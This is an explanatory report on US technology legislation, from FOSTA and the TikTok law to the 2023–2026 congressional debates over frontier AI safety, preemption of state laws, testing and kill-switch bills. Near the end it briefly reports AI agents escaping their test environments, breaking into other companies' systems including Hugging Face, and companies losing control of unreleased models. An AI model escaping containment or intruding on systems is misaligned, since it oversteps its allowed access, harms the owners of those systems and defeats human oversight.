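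Some companies also reacted before facing prosecution. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote. GAO found that after FOSTA and the Backpage seizure, many operators moved their sites overseas and buyers and sellers spread across other platforms, which made evidence harder to gather. Senator Warren and several colleagues later cited early research suggesting that sex workers had become less safe, and asked for a national study. Because the seizure and the signing came in the same week, it is hard to say how much of this the law caused. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but ruled that it doesn't cover speech that argues for legalizing prostitution or educates people about it, as the Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023) explains.

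The TikTok law had a firmer deadline, January 19, 2025, but two presidents declined to enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The outgoing Biden administration then said it would leave enforcement to its successor. Trump, who now wanted to save the app, ordered the Justice Department on his first day in office not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the delay four times. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Apple and Google risked fines of $5,000 per user for carrying TikTok, but they restored it to their app stores in February 2025 after the attorney general assured them they would face no penalties.

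A deal for TikTok closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of a new American venture. ByteDance is still the largest shareholder, with 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. ByteDance also kept the app's e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which bring in most of the revenue, according to Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the result looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

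The law probably forced a change of ownership that ByteDance would otherwise have refused. It is less clear whether the law removed the danger, and some members of Congress are still asking. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reports that TikTok's US security chief was due to answer a House committee's questions about Chinese involvement on September 15, 2026. The company pulled out, and Kommersant (2026), citing The Information, reports that its representatives are now due at a public roundtable on December 15.

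The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban took effect immediately, and prosecutors have used it. Court Watch reports that the first person convicted had sent AI-generated harassment to at least six women. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which took effect on May 19, 2026. Eight days earlier, the FTC reminded large platforms of the duty by letter. That day, the agency opened a website where victims can report companies that ignore their removal requests (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

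Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. A platform that missed the deadline on 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million. Meta could easily afford that, but a small forum might not survive it. These early steps give platforms a reason to comply, but they don't show how often platforms remove images within 48 hours or how many lawful pictures they also remove. The act does not require platforms to publish either figure.

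## AI in 2023 and 2024: hearings and forums without a frontier AI law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with one harmful use of AI. In the two years before it passed, members of Congress discussed rules for the most capable AI models themselves. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later its chief executive asked senators to regulate companies like his. The Congress then in session ended in January 2025 without passing any such rules.

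### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice. He said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before its risks became real, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

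Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain capability and withdraw the license from any company that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto computers outside the company's control, and independent auditors would check the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted experts to review AI products before they reached 100 million people, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs, and an agency that could recall products after release. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and didn't think this required a new agency.

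These proposals would work differently. Suppose a company builds a model that can screen job applicants and also help design a new virus. Under Altman's plan, the company would need a license because the model could help design a virus. Marcus's plan would require the company to persuade outside scientists that the model's benefits outweighed its harms. Under Montgomery's plan, the model might need no approval, but its use in hiring would be subject to rules, such as a requirement to test it for bias.

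The senators also disagreed, though not along party lines. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Peter Welch, a Democrat, said Congress "absolutely" had to create an agency. But Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that without money and scientific expertise, even ten new agencies would be no match for the companies. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, was open to licensing but couldn't picture a scheme that would cover such a broad technology.

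The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *"Oversight of AI" and "Artificial Intelligence in Government" Hearings*, describes a general consensus that AI should be regulated, but differing views on how and how much. Blumenthal acknowledged at the end of the hearing that it had raised the hard questions without answering them.

### A framework, nine forums and two reports

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that combined several of these ideas. It included licensing by an independent oversight body, legal liability for harms, and transparency requirements. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). No bill based on the whole framework appeared before that Congress ended, and the two senators' bill on evaluating advanced models came later.

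Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had started a separate process with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Between September 13 and December 6 they held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy and national security. More than 150 experts from companies, universities and advocacy groups took part. After the second forum, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that everyone there agreed that "government has to be involved", but that left open what the government should do.

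The four senators published a 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. They asked Congress to spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, pass a general privacy law and set transparency requirements, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2024). But they proposed no specific legislation, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, and left the drafting to committees. IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most other reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) were negative.

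The House started later, in February 2024, when its leaders set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its 273-page report recommended regulating AI sector by sector and in small steps, an approach that Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* describes as "light-touch". The report came out on December 17, 2024, just 17 days before that Congress ended, so it could only guide the next one.

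### Promises and an executive order

The White House moved faster than Congress, but the commitments it obtained from AI companies were voluntary and carried no penalties. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. At a hearing a few days later, Blumenthal commended the administration for recognizing the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

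Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, went further by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market had used. The administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test advanced models and write guidelines for their developers.

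A later president can cancel an executive order without asking Congress, so supporters of the AI Safety Institute wanted a law that would make the institute permanent. In July 2024 the Republican Party platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

### The bills to keep the AI Safety Institute

Young and Senate Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell wrote the Future of AI Innovation Act for this purpose. The institute would develop voluntary standards and work with national laboratories to test models. The bill didn't require companies to get a license or follow the standards, so it was far more modest than Altman's proposal.

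The committee still pulled the bill from a markup in May 2024 and postponed the session several times. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments, one of which would have replaced the whole text with a 10-year moratorium on rules based on Biden's order, according to Axios (2024). No other senator supported that amendment. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, after accepting another Cruz amendment. That amendment would stop federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI developers should, for instance, assess their systems' effects on equity, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

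Cruz objected that the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology companies, the news site MeriTalk reported. He also argued that some AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating the dangers of their own products, and that regulation could help China overtake the United States. The bill's standards were voluntary, which somewhat weakens his first objection. But voluntary standards can become requirements if agencies or courts later adopt them, and NIST's guidance already covered politically disputed subjects such as bias and misinformation.

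The House Science Committee approved a shorter version in September, also by voice vote. It would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability and authorized $10 million for it. Some Democrats called this far too little. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, replied that the amount was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. Democratic staff said a House-Senate conference could resolve the remaining differences.

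By late October, most of the large AI companies supported the bills. In a letter organized by a technology trade group and an advocacy group (ITI and ARI, 2024), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several groups that campaign for AI safety asked congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the end of the year. After the election, Obernolte was still "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would pass, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. But Democrat Bill Foster said that without more money the bill would be "just noise".

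But Republicans had just won the White House and the Senate, and Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee, so they had little reason to bargain over AI in December when they could write their own bills in January. The annual defense bill left out the institute, as did the year-end spending bill, which at first included the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Axios reported that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation. Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans then walked away. Young offered to rename and edit the bill, and complained that nobody had made "a substantive objection" to its basic approach.

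Cantwell reported the bill to the full Senate on December 18, according to U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). That was 140 days after her committee had approved it, and it expired about two weeks later. A bill by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar followed the same path. It would have made companies assess risks in detail before deploying AI in settings such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Even Thune, who became majority leader the day the bill expired, had not been able to get it a vote in time.

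The only AI provisions Congress had passed by then were in the defense bill. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) says they mainly set up defense pilot programs and did not substantially regulate the use of AI.

Although no law authorized the institute, the Trump administration kept it at NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That suggests many Republicans had objected more to its connection with Biden's order than to government testing of AI models.

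### Did the forums waste the best chance?

Schumer's defenders can argue that senators had to learn about AI before they could regulate it. Hawley said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached public attention. Republican John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by rushing to regulate. Some basic drafting questions were also unsettled. When Democrat Jon Ossoff asked which models a law should cover, Altman said it would be easiest to set a threshold for computing power but more accurate to define dangerous capabilities. He then improvised two examples, manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents.

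But the senators could have identified the main choices without nine forums. Graham and Hawley had already disagreed in May about agencies and lawsuits, and Hawley and Blumenthal had a framework covering both before the first forum met. By the end of October, Biden's order had also shown that drafters could use a computing threshold. A committee still had to choose between the options, because Schumer's working group had no power to do so. Only a markup would have forced members to vote on whether they wanted licensing.

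| Date | Event | Months after the May 2023 hearing |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their framework | 4 |
| September 13 to December 6, 2023 | Senators hold nine forums | 4 to 7 |
| May 15, 2024 | Working group publishes its roadmap | 12 |
| July 31, 2024 | Senate committee approves the institute bill | 14 |
| September 11, 2024 | House committee approves its version | 16 |
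| December 18, 2024 | Cantwell reports the Senate bill | 19 |
| January 3, 2025 | Bills expire | 20 |

The forums took only 12 weeks. The roadmap came out more than five months later, and the committee voted 11 weeks after that. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged passage unlikely by then, because the Senate was about to leave for its August recess in an election year. The slow follow-up therefore seems to have hurt the chances of legislation more than the forums did.

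Whether a quicker process would have produced a law is less clear. Republicans controlled the House, and Cruz would probably have opposed a licensing bill in 2023 at least as strongly as he opposed voluntary standards in 2024. The institute bill had a better chance. If its sponsors had brought it to the floor before the presidential campaign turned Biden's order into a party dispute, Cruz might have found fewer allies. By December 2024, according to Axios, the mood in Congress had moved from urgency about regulating AI to a hands-off approach.

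### What "regulate us" meant

At the May 2023 hearing, Democrat Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman's request for licensing was unusually specific, and Marcus, who distrusted the industry, vouched for his sincerity. But Altman told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for much more powerful systems that might take a long time to arrive, so his proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first.

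Altman was less definite about rules that would have affected OpenAI immediately. When Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to getting artists' consent before training models on their copyrighted work, he said artists should control their work and benefit from the technology, but he did not commit. He told Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer on legal liability. Montgomery also spoke in favor of regulation but opposed the agency at the center of Altman's plan, although she later told Democrat Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one.

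Some critics thought companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Altman said he wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leading developers, with lighter treatment for start-ups and open-source projects. That would protect small companies only until they caught up with the leaders, when they would need a license too. Marcus warned that if the system were badly designed, only big companies might be able to afford it.

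The October 2024 letter is better evidence of what the companies agreed on. In it they supported a particular bill, though it would not have required them to do anything. The same month, another trade group, TechNet (2024), asked Congress for a single federal standard to avoid a patchwork of state AI laws. Whether federal law should preempt state laws became the main dispute over AI in the next Congress.

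## The contest over state AI laws, 2025 to summer 2026

The companies that asked Congress in late 2024 for a single federal AI standard were worried about state legislatures, which had begun passing laws on deepfakes, discrimination by software and other uses of AI. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to block such laws before Congress had written a standard to replace them. After that failed, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed federal safety duties for AI developers in exchange for limits on states' power to regulate them.

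### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that also covered it. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

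Republicans lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so they were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such bills that aren't mainly about the budget, and a ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends federal money.

Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for grants. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Inside Privacy reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with them.

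The new version met the Senate's rules but gave senators another reason to dislike it, because a rural state could now lose broadband money for regulating deepfakes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to risking popular grants, and that some thought their own states had good AI laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. So did 260 legislators from every state, in a letter publicized by Encode, an AI safety group. A South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led the effort.

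Marsha Blackburn was worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, as Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP reported. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. On the evening of June 30, she joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after four the next morning, during a 27-hour voting session.

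### What the 99 senators agreed on

Cantwell wanted to protect state consumer laws, including ones on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn thought Congress should pass its own protections for children before it stopped states from acting. Even Cruz, who had written the Senate moratorium, must have voted to remove it, since Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal.

The 99 Senate votes to strike the moratorium overstate how many senators objected to it in principle, because Republicans who liked it had a good reason to let it go. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the moratorium was probably going to lose anyway, and fighting for it would have put the tax bill at risk. The Senate passed the full bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House then approved it by 218 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, had warned that she would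 vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

They are even weaker evidence of opposition to federal rules that would override state ones. In a Senate Commerce Committee statement, Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work together on a federal framework. Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption. In March 2026, according to the National Law Review, Blackburn herself released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. The senators had agreed to delete one clause, but they didn't have to agree on what federal law should say instead.

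### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt came in late 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led a push to put preemption into the annual defense bill, and major AI developers supported a federal standard, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that it was unclear what the text would have said, and that Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors strongly opposed including it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the provision, says parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers joined the opposition.

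On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, which he called a measure "that you have to build a separate coalition on", in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Leaders have little reason to endanger a must-pass bill for a provision that divides their party. Republican Senator Josh Hawley publicly welcomed the provision's removal.

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that some states were regulating activity beyond their borders. He also objected to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers.

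A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits, grants and federal agencies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
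- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The FTC would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order thus revived the link to broadband money that had helped defeat the moratorium. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it as a non-binding list of recommendations.

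The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI. States would not be allowed to regulate how companies develop models, or to penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

In return, the White House offered some federal protections for children but very little on frontier AI. It wanted national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand the most capable models. It did not propose requiring developers to test their models, submit to audits or report accidents, and it opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI.

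### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, who had co-led the House AI task force in 2024, supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she was motivated by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

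On June 4 they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, to get comments before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

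These companies would also have to hire independent private verifiers, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check whether their safeguards were adequate. Congress would establish the center in law and authorize $100 million a year for it, compared with its existing budget of $15 million.

In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning similar duties would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. States could still regulate how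 people and businesses use AI.

A company often can't change what a model does for its users without changing how it trains the model. For example, a state law that forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves looks like a rule about use if a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers. But a court might decide that the state is regulating development if the company has to retrain the model.

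Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did with a California law on meat sales. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead, and the Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses' operations. By the same reasoning, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override many states' chatbot laws. Some of these laws might have survived, because the draft was worded more narrowly than the moratorium and exempted activities after a model's release.

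More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock thought that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

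### What differing rules cost, and what preemption would risk

The best argument for national rules on AI development is that a company usually trains a model once and then offers it everywhere. If California dictates how the company trains it, people in Indiana get a model shaped by legislators they can't vote for. Two states could also make conflicting demands. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that companies might then have to build separate products or leave a state.

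So far, though, the state laws on frontier AI don't seem to conflict much. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found some differences. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But a company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

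These three laws also place little burden on start-ups, because they apply to companies that train extremely large models. Trump's concern about small companies fits broader laws better, such as California's rule on training data, which applies to developers of every size. Complying with differing frontier laws could become more expensive if many states demanded their own audits.

Supporters of a federal law can make a stronger case by pointing to what states cannot do. Illinois requires audits, but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by demanding little of them. He also notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety plan that describes the company's practices only in general terms. A federal agency could license auditors,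 set minimum standards for safety plans and draw on much more expertise than a state can.

Without a federal law, the government may also have to improvise. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that the government should have had clear powers and a fair procedure for using them, whether or not the order was justified.

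On the other side, the state laws already existed, while no federal law required frontier developers to do anything comparable. If Congress overrode the state laws, people would depend on federal officials to write good rules and enforce them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and two presidents had recently declined to enforce the TikTok law. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules would reduce the risk that they went unenforced, but it wouldn't make weak rules stronger.

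Preemption would also block laws that states have not written yet. Bullock considered this a bigger problem than the loss of existing laws, because states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does and may need stricter ones as models become more capable. The draft's three-year limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject, but states could not have responded to new risks in model development until 2029, and the technology could change a great deal by then.

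Many of the draft's critics did not oppose national rules in principle. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would support or accept what he called "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules only if it replaces them with strong federal rules on the same subject.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved toward that idea. On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, they and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill limited to frontier AI. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft so that they could develop a better bill.

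The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
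| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, with reports at least every six months |

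If a company's plan promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that it had run the tests, and the verifier would also assess whether the tests were any good. The verifier's standard, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, leaves a lot to judgment. If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate, the company would have to explain what it planned to do, but the bill leaves the deadline for fixing the problem to later regulations.

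The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Other federal officials could not restrict a model on the same grounds by other means. The company could ask for a quick hearing and later go to court.

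The FRONTIER Act would override state law on three subjects related to catastrophic risks: developer disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass laws to protect children from AI and regulate its use, and they could still enforce general laws. The new clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so states would lose their powers on these three subjects until Congress gave them back.

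It is also unclear whether the clause covers existing laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King reads this as applying to new state rules, while the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at statutes such as the existing ones in California, New York and Illinois. If the summary is right, there could be a gap in protection, because the clause has no delayed start and large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. Verifiers could start even later, because Commerce would first have to write rules and license them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

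King, who supports the bill, also criticizes its thresholds. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so one that had spent $12 billion on AI but had no revenue yet would fall into the lowest tier and would not need a safety plan. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

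Several critics of the June draft changed their minds. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but expected it to be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was meaningfully better than the draft, but that some important issues still had to be resolved. Both comments appear in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions, so they don't show how widely people supported the bill. TechNet, the trade group that had asked for a single federal standard in 2024, repeated that the country needed a federal framework for judging AI's national security risks.

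The Speaker referred the bill to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. As of September 9, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after that referral and no sponsors beyond the original six.

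## The alarm of autumn 2026: new bills, executive orders and an election

In July 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems.

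Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's small AI testing body, track how well AI systems can do this research on their own. Officials would learn from the tracking how fast the technology was moving, but it wouldn't enable them to slow it down.

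### The warnings of September

Over the summer there were also several incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

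The heads of the AI companies soon joined in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on September 12 that the industry had to slow down. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and that Elon Musk also gave his support. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. Senator Dick Durbin had said much the same about Altman's testimony in May 2023.

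In 2023 Altman wanted licenses for systems that might be years away, but the slowdown requested in 2026 would affect products the companies were already building. Each company would still lose less by slowing down if its rivals had to do the same, which may be why their leaders wanted the government involved.

Members of Congress responded within days. On September 13 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said Congress had already failed on social media and online foreign interference. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said it would take legislation to make every company accept them.

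Three days later, seven House Democrats and three Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, wrote to House leaders. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) connects the letter to the employees' warnings and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The members called the incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

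The same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking for binding federal safety standards, independent testing of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further. The groups also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of models they hadn't released. A law that applied only when a model went on sale would come too late to prevent such incidents.

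### What the rival bills would have done

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems. Companies would have to take part before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. Amodei was asking for less at the time. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, and he didn't endorse the senators' bill specifically.

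A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They said that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

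In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce his own measure on September 16 to require a shutdown mechanism. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill within a week.

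These proposals would apply at different times. Suppose a company builds agents to manage business software, and after release some of them start breaking into hospitals' computers. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, government testers might have discovered this tendency before release. The Lieu–Moran bill would make sure the company could stop the agents once the break-ins began, but would do nothing to find the tendency earlier. Sanders's ban might not cover the agents at all, since they can do serious damage without being superintelligent.

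Congress could in principle pass both a testing program and a shutdown rule. But a ban on superintelligence conflicts with the other approaches, which assume that companies will keep building more capable models and that the government should make them safer. So members who said Congress had to act on AI didn't necessarily want the same law.

### Why no vote followed

House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which lasted until after the November 3 election. He told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

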